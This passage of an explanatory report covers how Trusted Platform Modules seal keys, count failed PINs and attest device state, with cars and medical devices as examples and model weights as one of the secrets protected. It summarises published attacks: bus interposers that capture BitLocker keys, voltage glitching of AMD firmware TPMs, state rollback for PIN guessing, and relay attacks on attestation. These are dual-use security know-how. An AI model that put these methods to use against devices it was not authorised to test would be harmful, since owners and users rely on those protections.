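
From then on, the verifier can accept signatures from the attestation key. It can also issue a certificate for the key so that other verifiers don't have to repeat the procedure. The procedure depends on the TPM enforcing step 4 correctly. In August, the CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) described a flaw in the sample code for TPM makers that could let an attacker obtain a certificate for a false key.

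To protect privacy, a TPM signs with attestation keys separate from the endorsement key that identifies it, although a single key would be simpler. The endorsement key normally stays the same when the owner changes, so anyone who collected signatures made with it could link all of one car's records. A certificate authority can examine the endorsement key once and then vouch that an attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM, without revealing which one.

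Neither certificate shows which computer the TPM is attached to. The computer's manufacturer can certify the connection between the TPM and the main processor in a platform certificate. This certification matters more for a car than for an office PC, because a car owner has years to move a genuine TPM to another board.

Both keys may also have to last as long as the product does. For the kinds of key that TPMs have used until now, a large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public key and then forge signatures. Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026) announced that version 185 of the standard adds replacements for both endorsement and attestation keys that should resist this. Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* reports rules that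 let a maker call a TPM "PQC-ready" (ready for post-quantum cryptography) if it meets a particular PC profile, or "PQC-upgradable" if an update can bring it there. A carmaker would presumably want one or the other in a vehicle that will be on the road in 2045.

### What a quote contains

The signed statement of register values is a quote. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) describes it as two pieces of data, the attestation data and a signature over it. The tutorial *TPM2 Quote* lists the fields in the first piece:

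| Field | Contents | What a verifier can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Header | The fixed value for data generated by a TPM | Nobody wrote the statement outside the TPM |
| Type | A code for "quote" | It is not some other signed statement |
| Signer | The name of the attestation key | Which key to check the signature with |
| Extra data | Bytes that the requester supplied | Whether the quote answers this request |
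| Clock information | The TPM's clock, two restart counters and a "safe" flag | Whether the device has restarted since the last quote |
| Firmware version | The version of the TPM's own software | Whether the TPM has a known flaw |
| PCR selection | The list of registers included | Whether the quote covers the registers that matter |
| PCR digest | One hash over the selected registers' values | Whether the registers hold the expected values |

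The extra data usually contains a nonce, a random number the verifier has just generated. *TPM-Attest* (2026) explains that the TPM signs the nonce together with the register values, which prevents an attacker from reusing an old quote made when the software was genuine. The TPM does not interpret the nonce, so this protection depends on the verifier comparing the nonce in the quote with the one it sent.

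A quote includes a digest of the registers but not their values, because the standard has to support several hash functions at once and a full list of values could be too long for the TPM's response. Software on the device reads the values with a separate command and sends them with the quote. The verifier then hashes them and compares the result with the signed digest. If a program extends a register between the two commands, the comparison fails even though there was no attack. The device can avoid these false alarms by making the same comparison itself and asking for a new quote if it fails.

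### Sealing a secret to the software

A quote is useful only if the device can send it to someone, but sealing lets a device use its measurements without a connection. Software gives the TPM a secret and a condition, such as certain PCRs holding certain values. The TPM encrypts the two together and returns the result for storage. Later, the TPM releases the secret only if the PCRs meet the condition at that time.

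A sealed object holds only about 128 bytes, so a manufacturer cannot directly seal a model of several gigabytes. It would encrypt the weights with an ordinary key and seal that key. In October, the Trusted Computing Group described a similar arrangement in which SecEdge, a member company, uses a firmware TPM to keep an AI application encrypted in storage and locked to one device. At start-up, a protected program checks the application, decrypts it and loads it into memory. The group promotes TPMs and reported no attempt to break the arrangement, so the example shows that sealing a model is practical but not how well it resists attack.

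In the toy example, the manufacturer could seal the weight key to 28, the register's value after the operating system has started. With bad firmware, the register would hold 35 at that point and the TPM would not release the key. With genuine software, the TPM releases the key, then the computer measures the model and the register changes to 24. With a real hash in place of the toy rule, no later measurement could feasibly return the register to its earlier value before the next restart. Malicious software that arrives an hour later therefore cannot get the key from the TPM, although it may still find a copy in memory if the start-up software did not erase it. The TPM cannot protect the key after releasing it, so the rest of the system has to keep it safe. Tesla's weight key was exposed at that stage, in the memory of a processor that had just decrypted it.

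Although a TPM is passive, sealing lets it keep secrets from altered firmware. If the key to the driving model is sealed, altered firmware can start the car's computer but cannot load the model. The same happens after a legitimate update that nobody prepared for, since new firmware changes the registers too. One remedy is to seal the secret to any set of register values that the manufacturer has signed, instead of to fixed values. Each update then comes with its own signed set, and the TPM checks the signature before it releases the secret.

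### Counters that only go up

Signed sets of values remain valid after a software update. An owner who prefers last year's software, or an attacker with a working exploit for it, could therefore reinstall it along with its signed values, and the TPM would release the key.

A TPM can store counters that software can raise but never lower. The manufacturer can sign the values for version 7 on the condition that one of these counters is no higher than 7. When version 8 first runs successfully, it raises the counter to 8. The TPM then no longer releases the key to version 7, even if the register values are right and the signature is valid. The owner can avoid this by never letting version 8 run, so the manufacturer also needs a way to detect cars that have stopped updating.

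Other counters record restarts. One goes up at every full reset, and another when the computer resumes from sleep or hibernation. In an example from the Trusted Computing Group, a computer proves that it is in a trusted state, switches to untrusted software, carries out a transaction, restarts, and proves again that it is in a trusted state. Both proofs are genuine, and without a counter they would look like one uninterrupted period. Each quote includes the counter, so the verifier can see that the computer restarted between the two proofs. To protect privacy, the TPM may disguise the count so that a verifier can tell that it changed but cannot learn the number.

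The TPM's clock is weaker evidence. Software can set it forward but not back. Clearing the TPM for a new owner resets both the clock and the restart counters. The clock may run up to 15% fast or slow before software adjusts it. Some TPMs save it to permanent memory only about every 70 minutes, so after a sudden power cut it can resume from a time more than an hour old. The "safe" flag in a quote indicates when this may have happened. The clock can put events in order, but an investigator needs another source for the exact minute of a crash.

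### Lockout after wrong guesses

Software can protect a key with a password or PIN as well as with register values. People choose short PINs, so the TPM limits guessing. It counts failed attempts, and when the count reaches a limit, it stops accepting passwords and PINs for the keys under this protection. It then lowers the count by one after each waiting period. The limit and the waiting period are adjustable.

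If a TPM allows 32 failed guesses and takes one off the count every ten minutes, an attacker gets 144 guesses a day after the first 32. Finding a four-digit PIN takes about 5,000 guesses on average, or 35 days. A six-digit PIN takes about nine and a half years. Without a limit, an attacker making 33 guesses a second, the rate at which the Berlin team attempted its glitch, could try all 10,000 four-digit PINs in five minutes. With the limit, four digits may be enough against a thief who has little time, but not against an owner who can keep guessing for a month.

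The count of failed tries has to survive a power cut, or an attacker could reset it by unplugging the device after every few guesses. This is evidently not trivial to get right, since Trusted Computing Group's *Errata for TCG Trusted Platform Module Library* (2026) lists a correction to how the sample code handles failed tries after an improper shutdown.

Anyone who can send commands to the TPM can trigger the lockout on purpose by guessing wrongly, which can be a nuisance or a danger. Software can exempt a key from the lockout when it creates the key. This is reasonable if the password is long and random. A ventilator that has to start in an emergency should probably not depend on a key that the lockout can block.

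### A separate chip or part of the main one

The TPM standard defines what commands do but not what kind of hardware runs them. The CERT Coordination Center distinguishes discrete chips, integrated hardware, firmware TPMs and the software TPMs that cloud companies provide to virtual machines. The first three are options for physical products.

| | Discrete | Integrated | Firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
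| Where it runs | On its own chip on the circuit board | On a dedicated security processor inside the main chip | On the main chip's ordinary processor, in a protected mode |
| Added cost | A chip (typically a few dollars at most), board space and wiring | Included in the price of the main chip | Little beyond software, if the processor has such a mode |
| How commands arrive | Over wiring on the board | Inside the main chip | Inside the main chip |
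| Where it keeps its state | In its own permanent memory | Inside the main chip, or encrypted in separate storage | Usually encrypted in the board's ordinary storage |

*Trusted Platform Module ST33TPHF2XSPI* (Collart, 2026) describes a discrete TPM from STMicroelectronics that comes in two versions for two common kinds of wiring. The company wrote the document for a formal security evaluation against a standard set of requirements for TPMs. Buyers can compare such evaluations between makers. This is harder with a firmware TPM, whose security also depends on the main processor and everything else that runs in the protected mode.

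The TPM's location also affects how well its resets are protected. Its registers return to their starting values when it resets, so it must never reset unless the main processor resets too. Otherwise, software could refill the cleared registers with the measurements of a genuine start-up. If the TPM and processor share a chip, the manufacturer can build the reset connection into the silicon. With a discrete TPM, the connection runs across the board, where someone who has opened the case can reach it, along with the wiring that carries the commands.

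A discrete TPM stores its state more securely because its counters, seeds and count of failed PIN guesses stay inside the chip. A firmware TPM usually keeps them in a storage chip that also holds other data, and encryption prevents an attacker from reading or altering them there. With encryption alone, however, an attacker could still copy the whole storage chip, use up the allowed PIN guesses and then write the old copy back, which would restore the earlier failure count and counter values. The Trusted Computing Group therefore expects makers who store state outside the TPM to document how they protect it against such rollback as well as against reading and tampering. One solution is a counter in the main processor that the attacker cannot reach. A product designer who chooses a firmware TPM to save a few dollars should check whether the processor has such a counter.

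## What a trusted platform module guarantees, and the attacks that have broken it

A TPM offers five guarantees. Each holds only under a condition that the TPM cannot enforce by itself.

| Guarantee | Condition it rests on |
|---|---|
| Keys stay inside the TPM | Nobody can read its internal state, including any part that the maker stores elsewhere in encrypted form |
| Registers cannot return to an earlier value before a restart | The TPM resets only when the main processor does |
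| A quote comes from a genuine TPM | Only the TPM can use the attestation key, and the certificate authority certified the right key |
| A sealed secret opens only in the right state | The measurements reach the TPM unchanged, and nobody records the secret on its way out |
| An attacker gets only a limited number of guesses at a PIN | Nobody can undo the count of wrong guesses |

Attackers have defeated TPMs by breaking one of the conditions that the guarantees depend on, without having to reverse SHA-256. The easiest condition to break depends mostly on whether the TPM is a separate chip or part of the main processor.

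### The wires to a discrete chip

Extracting secrets from inside a discrete TPM is hard. In 2010 the researcher Christopher Tarnovsky did so with an Infineon chip, using acid to expose the circuit, a focused ion beam to cut into it and needles to tap its internal wiring. In *TPM Genie*, Boone (2018) pointed out that chip makers had worked hard to resist such expensive attacks but had ignored a much cheaper one, on the wires that carry commands and responses across the circuit board.

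Boone, who worked at the security firm NCC Group, built an interposer to demonstrate this. In some computers the TPM is on a small plug-in card, so an attacker can fit the interposer between the card and the board within minutes, without soldering. The interposer then waits for the command that extends a register.

Suppose the attacker has also replaced the firmware. In the toy example, the genuine firmware measures 12 and the bad firmware 13. The main processor hashes the bad firmware correctly and sends 13, but the interposer changes it to 12. The register then passes through 28 and ends at 24, just as it would with the right software. The TPM, still working correctly, releases the weight key at 28 and signs a valid quote at 24.

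The standard lets software attach an authentication code to a command, which would reveal that the command had been altered, but the code is optional for commands that extend a register. Boone found that developers generally left out the optional parts of the standard. His tool worked with only one kind of wiring, and he left support for TPM 2.0 to later work.

An attacker can also use an interposer against the rest of the computer. Some small computers get their random numbers from the TPM, so an attacker who replaces those numbers can predict the keys made from them. Boone also found more than 30 memory errors in Linux and in four widely used start-up programs, many of them in code that used the lengths given in the TPM's responses without checking them. He crashed Linux by altering one length. He concluded that a discrete TPM can make a device easier to attack if the attacker has physical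 access.

An attacker who only wants a sealed secret does not have to change the device's software. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, by default seals the disk key to the TPM's registers and asks for no PIN. A thief can switch on a stolen laptop and let the genuine software start. The registers then hold the expected values, so the TPM releases the key as designed, and the thief can record it on its way to the processor.

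HP (2026) says this attack takes $20 of hardware and less than a minute. HP has a reason to make the attack sound easy, because it sells a defence against it. But Ian Pratt, who runs security for HP's PC business, said in ITPro's *It's not a good look for the PC ecosystem as a whole* that a class at the Black Hat security conference had taught the technique, including a way to disable the switch that detects an open case. A carmaker that seals its weight key to a discrete TPM faces the same attack, and the car's owner has far longer than a minute to carry it out.

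The Trusted Computing Group's *CPU to TPM Bus Protection Guidance* (2023) describes another way to get a sealed secret. The attacker moves the TPM to their own board and sends it the measurements of a genuine start-up, which they can copy from the log. The TPM's registers then hold the right values, so it releases the secret even though the genuine software never ran on that board. Resetting only the TPM, through its exposed reset wire, could have much the same effect without moving the chip.

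### Encrypting the link

TPM 2.0 already includes a defence against eavesdropping, the encrypted session. The software checks the TPM's endorsement certificate, generates a random number and encrypts it with the TPM's public key. Only that TPM can decrypt the number, so the software and the TPM can derive keys from it that stay hidden from an interposer. They use these keys to encrypt secrets and authenticate each message.

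Without the certificate check, an interposer can present its own public key, decrypt the number and read everything that follows. Boone found no driver that made this check. The software must also use a session for every command that matters, because one command sent in plain text may expose the secret.

An encrypted session does not protect against an attacker who moves the TPM to another board, because the attacker's software can open a session too. The Trusted Computing Group therefore suggests storing a second secret in the main processor, where only the earliest start-up software can read it. At each start-up, that software extends the secret into a register in the TPM's permanent memory, over an encrypted session. The TPM releases the weight key only if this register holds the right value. This value is not confidential, but an attacker cannot produce it on another board without the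 processor's secret.

The defence now depends on the main processor. Kühnapfel and colleagues made Tesla's Autopilot chip run their own start-up software, and an attacker who could do the same to a chip holding such a secret could probably read the secret. That would still take much more work than recording the signals on a few wires.

HP's TPM Guard, announced in March 2026, combines both defences. It encrypts the link between the TPM and the processor, and it ties the TPM to one device so it does not work elsewhere. HP worked with AMD and Intel on the design and planned to deliver it as a firmware update in July. HP's announcement describes no independent test. The company has proposed the technology to the Trusted Computing Group as a standard, but Pratt told ITPro that a new TPM standard would probably take a couple of years to roll out.

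Until then, manufacturers can make the wires harder to reach. Boone recommended soldering the TPM to the board, covering it with epoxy resin and running its wires through an inner layer of the board. Dell points users to a password that its computers can request at each start-up, before the disk key crosses the wires. This works for an office laptop, but a ventilator or a delivery robot that restarts at night may have nobody there to type it.

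### Reading out a firmware TPM

A firmware TPM has no exposed wires to tap. Boone thought putting the TPM in the same package as the main processor would be the most resilient solution, because an attacker would need expensive equipment to reach the silicon. Five years later, in *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) extracted the entire state of AMD's firmware TPM without opening the chip, using equipment that cost less than $200.

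AMD's firmware TPM runs on a small security processor inside the main chip. It keeps its state in the board's flash storage, encrypted with keys derived from a secret unique to each chip. Researchers disturbed the security processor's supply voltage until it ran their own program, which gave them what they needed to compute the storage keys. They then decrypted a copy of the flash storage on another computer.

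This defeated several guarantees. The TPM enforces a condition, such as a register value or a PIN, by checking it before decrypting a secret. The encryption does not depend on the condition, so an attacker who has the keys can decrypt the secret without meeting the condition. With the seeds, the attacker could presumably also imitate the TPM and sign false quotes.

The researchers succeeded on three machines with two generations of AMD processors. With practice, they needed two to three hours for a new device. They have to do the difficult part only once per chip, and can then read and decrypt a fresh copy of the storage in about 15 minutes. Jacob and colleagues point out that someone could extract the chip's secret before the computer reaches its buyer, so a dishonest supplier or reseller could sell the machine and return for the data years later.

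Whether a PIN still protected the data depended on how the software used it. BitLocker can encrypt the disk key with the PIN before the TPM seals it, so an attacker who gets past the TPM still has to guess the PIN. Without the TPM's limit on guesses, a graphics card can try about 1,000 PINs a second, which breaks a four-digit PIN in at most ten seconds and a six-digit PIN in at most 17 minutes. A long random passphrase would still resist guessing. At the time of the research, the Linux tool systemd-cryptenroll left the PIN check entirely to the TPM, so once the researchers had the TPM's state, they could read the disk key directly. They proposed to the tool's maintainers that the PIN become part of the encryption.

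A software update cannot remove the weakness from existing processors. On AMD's oldest Ryzen generations, an attacker does not need fault injection, because a mistake in the fixed start-up program lets other code run. Intel has added circuits to its security processor that detect fault injection.

### The key that identifies a Tesla

Tesla's infotainment computer uses one of those older AMD processors. Tesla had earlier stored the credentials that identify a car to the company's servers in plain text, partly on a memory card, but then moved them into the firmware TPM. It also used the TPM to seal the key to the storage area that holds the driver's call logs, calendar, Wi-Fi passwords, past locations and logins for services such as Gmail.

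Werling and colleagues applied the faulTPM method to this computer in 2023. They also needed some top-level keys that the TPM derives from its seeds when needed instead of storing. The TPM standard leaves part of that calculation to the maker, so the researchers had to work out AMD's version from its code. They then unsealed both the credentials and the disk keys. The credentials gave them access to server functions that Tesla provides only for cars.

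The researchers had to repeat the glitch at every restart to run their own software, and Tesla told them it was relieved about this. But a copied key remains useful after the computer restarts, and nobody can patch the processor to prevent the attack. Tesla did not comment on the extraction of the credentials. Its servers could presumably still refuse a car's credentials if Tesla noticed someone misusing them.

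The researchers also switched on rear seat heaters that Tesla had locked, but Tesla told them that a 2022 software release had made this setting require a valid signature. A separate controller checks the signature, so full control of the infotainment computer is no longer enough to switch on the heaters. The signing key never enters the car, so an attacker cannot extract it there.

For a product whose owner may be the attacker, a discrete TPM with encrypted sessions is probably the better choice, provided the developers use the sessions correctly. If the software will send secrets in plain text, a firmware TPM at least makes the attack take a few hours instead of a minute.

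### Turning back the count of wrong guesses

Many of the same researchers attacked firmware TPMs in a different way this year, without extracting any of the TPM's own keys. In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) restored old copies of a TPM's state to erase its record of wrong PIN guesses. They presented the work in November at ACM CCS, a leading computer security conference.

Many newer PCs use a counter inside the flash chip to detect an old copy of the TPM's state. The processor raises the counter as the state changes, and at start-up it reads the current value from the chip. The chip authenticates this value with a key it shares with the processor. An old copy no longer matches the counter, so the processor rejects it.

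The researchers found three ways around this:

- AMD's processors never check that the counter really went up. An interposer on the flash chip's wires can block the command and report success, and the old copy then still matches.
- Flash chips from Winbond, which has more than a quarter of the market, leak the authentication key when an attacker disturbs their supply voltage. The attacker can then forge any counter value. Intel's processors use the same starting value for this key at every start-up, so a single leak is enough.
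- Two AMD desktops without such a counter accepted an old copy straight away.

The Intel machines they tested without a counter in the flash chip rejected old copies. Intel apparently has another protection in the processor itself.

Microsoft documents a limit of 32 wrong guesses, followed by one guess every ten minutes. At that rate, an attacker would need about 10 million minutes, or 19 years, to try all 1,000,000 six-digit PINs.

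The attack gives the attacker 32 new guesses after every restart. On an Intel laptop, the researchers' equipment automatically typed PINs at BitLocker's start-up prompt, restarted the machine and restored the old state, averaging 34.1 guesses a minute. At that rate, trying a million PINs takes just over 20 days. The version in the conference proceedings gave 26 days, before the researchers sped up their equipment. Both figures are worst cases, and an attacker would need half as long on average.

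| PIN length | Guess limit working | Old state restored, Windows sign-in | Old state restored, disk PIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 69 days | 40 hours | 5 hours |
| 6 digits | 19 years | 168 days | 20 days |
| 8 digits | 1,903 years | 46 years | 6 years |

The Windows Hello sign-in screen is slower to attack because Windows allows only five guesses per restart. BitLocker accepts a four-digit disk PIN only if an administrator lowers the minimum length.

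In their demonstration, the researchers tried 236 PINs, ending with the correct one, in just under seven minutes, but they did not run the full 20-day attack. That would need 31,250 restarts without a serious failure, which is plausible but untested. The comparison with 19 years understates the effect on their laptop, because its TPM allowed another guess every two hours instead of every ten minutes. With that limit working, the search would have taken 228 years.

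Restoring an old copy of the TPM's state might also restore the counter values that stop outdated software from getting keys. If so, an owner could save the state, install an update and later return to the earlier version. Werling and colleagues tested only the guess limit, but they found signs in Tesla's published version of an open-source start-up program that Tesla has used counters in flash chips.

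These counters also make repairs harder. A faulty supply voltage broke the flash chip in one of the researchers' laptops, and they could not replace the chip because the processor accepts only the key it shares with the original. The laptop's manufacturer offered to replace the whole board. An independent garage could face the same problem with a faulty driving computer.

### What AMD, Intel and Microsoft replied

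The researchers told AMD about the blocked counter in February and later proposed two possible firmware fixes. By the time they published, AMD had passed the report to internal review but had not committed to a fix. AMD now tracks the flaw as CVE-2026-43613, according to TechRadar's *A 19-year BitLocker PIN crack just became a 20-day job*. A fix would probably reach owners slowly. Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* notes that each PC maker would have to prepare its own update, and many affected machines are already out of support.

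Intel responded that the research "did not demonstrate a vulnerability in an Intel component". It regards the reused starting value as a weakness rather than a vulnerability because an attacker can exploit it only after the Winbond chip has leaked its key. The researchers agree, but the reused value allows one leak to compromise the laptop permanently. They suggest that Intel return to its older protection on machines with Winbond chips. Winbond is evaluating the problem and may redesign the chip, but has given no date.

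Microsoft rated the attack on Windows Hello as moderate and below its threshold for an immediate fix, but agreed to raise the recommended minimum PIN from four digits to six. TechRadar reports that a test version of Windows 11 already makes six digits the default for personal accounts, although users can still choose four. Microsoft's BitLocker team is handling the attack on disk PINs separately.

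The researchers advise users to add at least two digits to their PINs, which makes the attack take at least a hundred times as long. This is easy and works on every affected machine, but it doesn't protect products that start without a PIN, as most cars' computers and medical devices presumably do.

### Mistakes in shared code

Several makers build their TPMs on the Trusted Computing Group's sample code, so a mistake in that code can appear in different companies' products. In June 2025, the server maker MiTAC Computing relayed an AMD notice about such a flaw, which could let an attacker read data from the TPM or disrupt it.

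Intel researchers found two further flaws, which became public in August 2026. An attacker can exploit either one without opening the device, but needs administrator-level access to the TPM's commands. The first is the leak already mentioned, which can lead to a certificate for a false key. The second lets an attacker decrypt messages encrypted to the endorsement key by measuring small differences in how long the TPM takes to decrypt data.

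Both flaws undermine the procedure a verifier uses to link an attestation key to a genuine TPM. An attacker who can decrypt the verifier's random secret without the TPM also avoids the TPM's check on the attestation key. They can return the secret, get a certificate for a key they made in ordinary software, and sign any register values with it. The verifier would see a valid certificate and a correct signature.

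AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* rates the severity of the flaws at 8.5 and 8.3 out of 10. AMD began sending fixes to device makers in May and finished most of those for its embedded processors, which manufacturers build into other products, in July. An update does not undo an earlier forgery, because the attacker's certificate remains valid until the authority revokes it. Checking the firmware version in a quote does not reveal the forgery either, since whoever holds a false key can write any version number. A manufacturer may therefore have to update its devices, revoke the old certificates and re-enrol every attestation key.

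The CERT Coordination Center lists products from AMD and Intel as affected, but it is unclear how far the problem extends beyond them. Of the 37 organisations in its notice, it lists four as not affected and 31 as unknown. The unknown group includes Infineon, Nuvoton and STMicroelectronics, which make discrete TPMs, and a security unit at Toyota. STMicroelectronics refers customers to its own security page.

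### What certification tests

Buyers often choose a discrete TPM because it has a certificate under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. The maker first describes what the chip protects, the attacks it should resist and the assumptions made about its surroundings, as STMicroelectronics did for the ST33. A licensed laboratory then examines the design and tries to break the chip, using methods such as probing, fault injection and side channels. A national authority reviews the results and issues the certificate.

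The certificate is good evidence that an attacker with a few hundred dollars of equipment cannot easily extract the chip's keys the way the Berlin researchers extracted them from AMD's firmware TPM. It is not proof, because a laboratory has limited time and tests mainly for the kinds of attack its experts already know. In 2019 researchers recovered signing keys from a certified STMicroelectronics TPM by measuring how long its signatures took.

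The laboratory evaluates only the chip. It does not check whether a car's software uses encrypted sessions, whether an attacker can reach the wires, or whether the program that makes the first measurement is safe from tampering. HP describes the attack on the wires as targeting traffic between a "certified" TPM and the processor. A certified chip still sends a secret in plain text if the software requests it without encryption.

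A certificate also covers only particular versions of the chip's hardware and firmware. If the maker fixes a flaw like those of August 2026, the new firmware may need another assessment before it is certified. A medical device company that promises customers a certified TPM might then have to choose for some months between the certified firmware and the repaired firmware.

### What a TPM never promised

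Even a TPM that nobody has attacked leaves five things open:

- **That measured code is good.** A program with a dangerous flaw has a valid hash too.
- **That unmeasured parts are sound.** The registers contain nothing about a camera, cable or motor controller that no software has measured.
- **That inputs are true.** A Tesla with an added module on its CAN bus could show the same register values as one without.
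- **That nothing changes after start-up.** A pulse like those fired at the robot arm can corrupt the weights in memory without changing any register.
- **That the device keeps working.** A TPM can withhold a key from altered software, but it cannot steer a car to the roadside or keep a ventilator running.

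## Proving a device's state to someone else

A TPM's quote has no effect until someone outside the device requests it, checks it and acts on the result, a procedure called remote attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), written by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, sets out the usual vocabulary. It defines who does what but leaves the message formats to others.

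### Who checks and who decides

The attester is the device whose state is in question, and it produces evidence of that state. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values and issues a verdict, which the relying party uses to make a decision. For example, a CT scanner could be the attester, its manufacturer's server the verifier, and the hospital's image archive the relying party, which decides whether to accept the scanner's images.

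The TPM's maker also has a role, because its certificate is a basis for trusting the key that signs the evidence. Another role is supplying the reference values, which the company that wrote the software normally does. One company can fill several of these roles, and a carmaker that checks its own cars before sending them updates fills nearly all of them.

With a separate verifier, the archive does not need a list of approved hashes for every scanner model. In the passport arrangement, the scanner sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed verdict and shows it to the archive. In the background-check arrangement, the scanner sends its evidence to the archive, which forwards it to the verifier and receives the verdict. The passport arrangement reveals less because the archive does not see the evidence, which lists exact software versions and would help an attacker pick a known flaw.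 However, the verdict can become outdated before it expires. If it is valid for a day and someone tampers with the scanner an hour after the check, the scanner will still appear sound for 23 hours.

### A swapped model, step by step

Suppose a car checks the signatures on its programs but not on its driving model, and the owner replaces the model file with an altered one. Before sending the car the key for a new model, the carmaker's key server requests attestation. Under the toy register rule, the genuine software has measurements of 12, 45 and 30, and the register ends at 24. The altered model has a measurement of 31 instead of 30, so the register ends at 25.

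| Step | What happens with this car | What the step prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | The verifier sends a new random number | Reuse of a quote from before the swap |
| Quote | The TPM signs the register value, 25, with the random number | A false register value written by software |
| Event log | The car sends its list of measurements: 12, 45, 31 | A bare mismatch that gives no clue to its cause |
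| Replay | The verifier recomputes the register from the log and also gets 25 | An edited log |
| Comparison | The verifier finds 12 and 45 on its list of reference values, but not 31 | Approval of bad software that the car recorded accurately |
| Verdict | The verifier signs a statement that the model is unknown | A verdict that someone changed on the way |
| Action | The key server withholds the key | Delivery of the new model to an altered car |

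The comparison reveals the mismatch if the log is accurate, and the replay reveals it if the log has been edited. The owner's software can also send nothing, but in Birkholz and colleagues' scheme a relying party distrusts a device until it has a good verdict.

If the reference values don't include the hash of a carmaker's new model, the verifier can't distinguish that model from an altered one. The hash therefore has to be added before the update goes out.

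### When nobody measured the model

If the car's start-up software stops measuring once the operating system is running, the register ends at 28 whether the model is genuine or altered. The server sends the key in both cases because the quote is valid, the log matches it, and every entry is on the list. The evidence is accurate, but it covers only the firmware and the operating system.

Measured boot was developed for firmware and operating systems, while a model is an ordinary large file that an application opens later. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, notes that measuring the model takes engineering work that not every operator does today. He points to one existing method, a Linux component called IMA, which can hash files as programs open them and extend a register with the results.

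The verifier must check that the log includes an entry for the model, as well as that every entry is approved. Otherwise, a log containing only 12 and 45 would pass, since both are approved. The verifier must also require entries for smaller files that affect the model's behaviour, such as a camera's calibration or the score above which a polyp detector draws a box around a suspected polyp. An attacker who can change that score can change what the detector marks without altering the weights.

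### Old measurements under a new signature

The random number shows that the TPM signed the quote after the challenge, but not when the computer took the measurements. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a device that stores its start-up values until it gets a network connection. A scanner that started on 1 March can produce a fresh quote on 28 March, but the measurements in it date from 1 March. If a pulse or a hostile program corrupted the weights in memory on 10 March, the registers would not change.

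Run-time measurement narrows this gap. The program described earlier, which hashes the weights in memory piece by piece, can record its results in a register. If it extends the register after every full pass, and a pass takes 66 seconds, the log grows by about 37,000 entries in four weeks, and the verifier has to replay them all. Extending the register only when the program finds an error keeps the log short, but then an attacker can stop the program without leaving a sign. One summary entry an hour is a reasonable compromise. It adds 672 entries in four weeks, and the verifier can compare the number of entries with the TPM's clock to see whether the checks stopped.

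*AttestLLM* (2025) describes a way to check language models that run on a user's own device. A timer in a protected part of the processor triggers a check of a few selected layers after every set number of generated words or word fragments. If the check fails, the device resets. A longer interval requires less computation but leaves more time for tampering. Checking only some layers also reduces computation but can delay detection. If a product picked two of 32 layers at random each time, it would take 16 checks on average to catch a change in one layer.

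The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the model's weights only once, at start-up, and reuses that hash in the signed evidence for every later answer. This saves a lot of computation, but if the weights changed in memory afterwards, the evidence would still contain the original hash.

### Accelerators, cameras and hidden modules

The accelerators, cameras, network controllers and storage chips in a driving computer usually have their own firmware. Altered accelerator firmware could change every planned path while the main processor's registers stayed the same. The main processor often can't read another chip's firmware, so the other chip has to supply evidence of what its firmware is.

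Birkholz and colleagues use the term composite device for a machine whose parts each produce evidence about themselves, which one lead part collects and sends to the verifier. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry body DMTF, standardises the exchange inside the machine. The main processor asks a part for its certificate, sends it a random number, and receives signed measurements of its firmware. The two can also set up an encrypted connection, which keeps an interposer between them from reading or changing the traffic.

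The protocol requires every part to have a key, a certificate and software to answer requests, which many cheap sensors lack. It also covers only parts that the main processor addresses. The modules that unlock Tesla's Full Self-Driving need not answer a request for a certificate, so message authentication is the better defence against them.

### The cuckoo attack

A tampered device can pass verification by forwarding its challenge to an unmodified one. Suppose the owner of the car with the altered model forwards the verifier's random number to an unmodified car of the same type. That car's TPM signs a correct quote, and the owner sends it back. The quote passes the verifier's checks because the random number is new, the signature is genuine and the register holds 24. Security researchers call this a cuckoo attack.

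Response time does not reveal that an attacker is forwarding the messages, because forwarding them over a mobile network might add only 50 milliseconds. A TPM on its own chip typically takes a few tenths of a second to sign, and that time varies.

A verifier can keep a record of which attestation key belongs to which car and reject a quote from any other. This stops an owner from using a quote from a friend's car or buying one over the internet. But an owner can still leave the car's original computer untouched, powered and connected in the boot, where it answers every challenge correctly while a second computer does the driving.

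Server operators have run into the same problem this year. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections, normally uses a certificate to prove which server has answered. Some newer versions use attestation evidence instead. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, formally analysed two of these versions and found that an attacker could divert a connection to a different server, because the evidence established what software the server ran but no longer which server it was.

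Sardar (2026) showed in July how an attacker in the middle can forward the random number to a genuine device and return its evidence. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers had tested seven ways of tying evidence to a connection and that none prevented such relaying. The affected products include the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately. By September, the IETF's *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026), a draft that argues against this whole group of designs, counted 14 published security advisories, 13 of them rated high or critical.

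According to the draft, the evidence has to include a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the verifier and another to the healthy device, each with a different secret, so the healthy device's evidence contains the wrong secret for the verifier's connection. For this to work, the healthy device must take the secret from its own connection and must not sign any value that a stranger supplies. A TPM signs whatever extra data software gives it, so the software around it has to enforce this rule.

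For the car with two computers, the carmaker could tie attestation to the ability to drive. If the steering controller accepted only commands authenticated with a key sealed in the original computer's TPM, the second computer could not steer the car. To get around this, the owner would have to extract that key or break into the original computer while it ran.

Platform certificates help with a related trick, in which the attacker moves the TPM to another board. The computer's maker signs a list of the parts it shipped together, typically with serial numbers, and the verifier compares the list with what the device reports. But software reads and sends the serial numbers, so altered software can report the expected ones. The check is stronger when the parts can prove their identity with their own keys, as in SPDM. Someone also has to issue a new certificate after each repair.

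### Attesting a model and its answers

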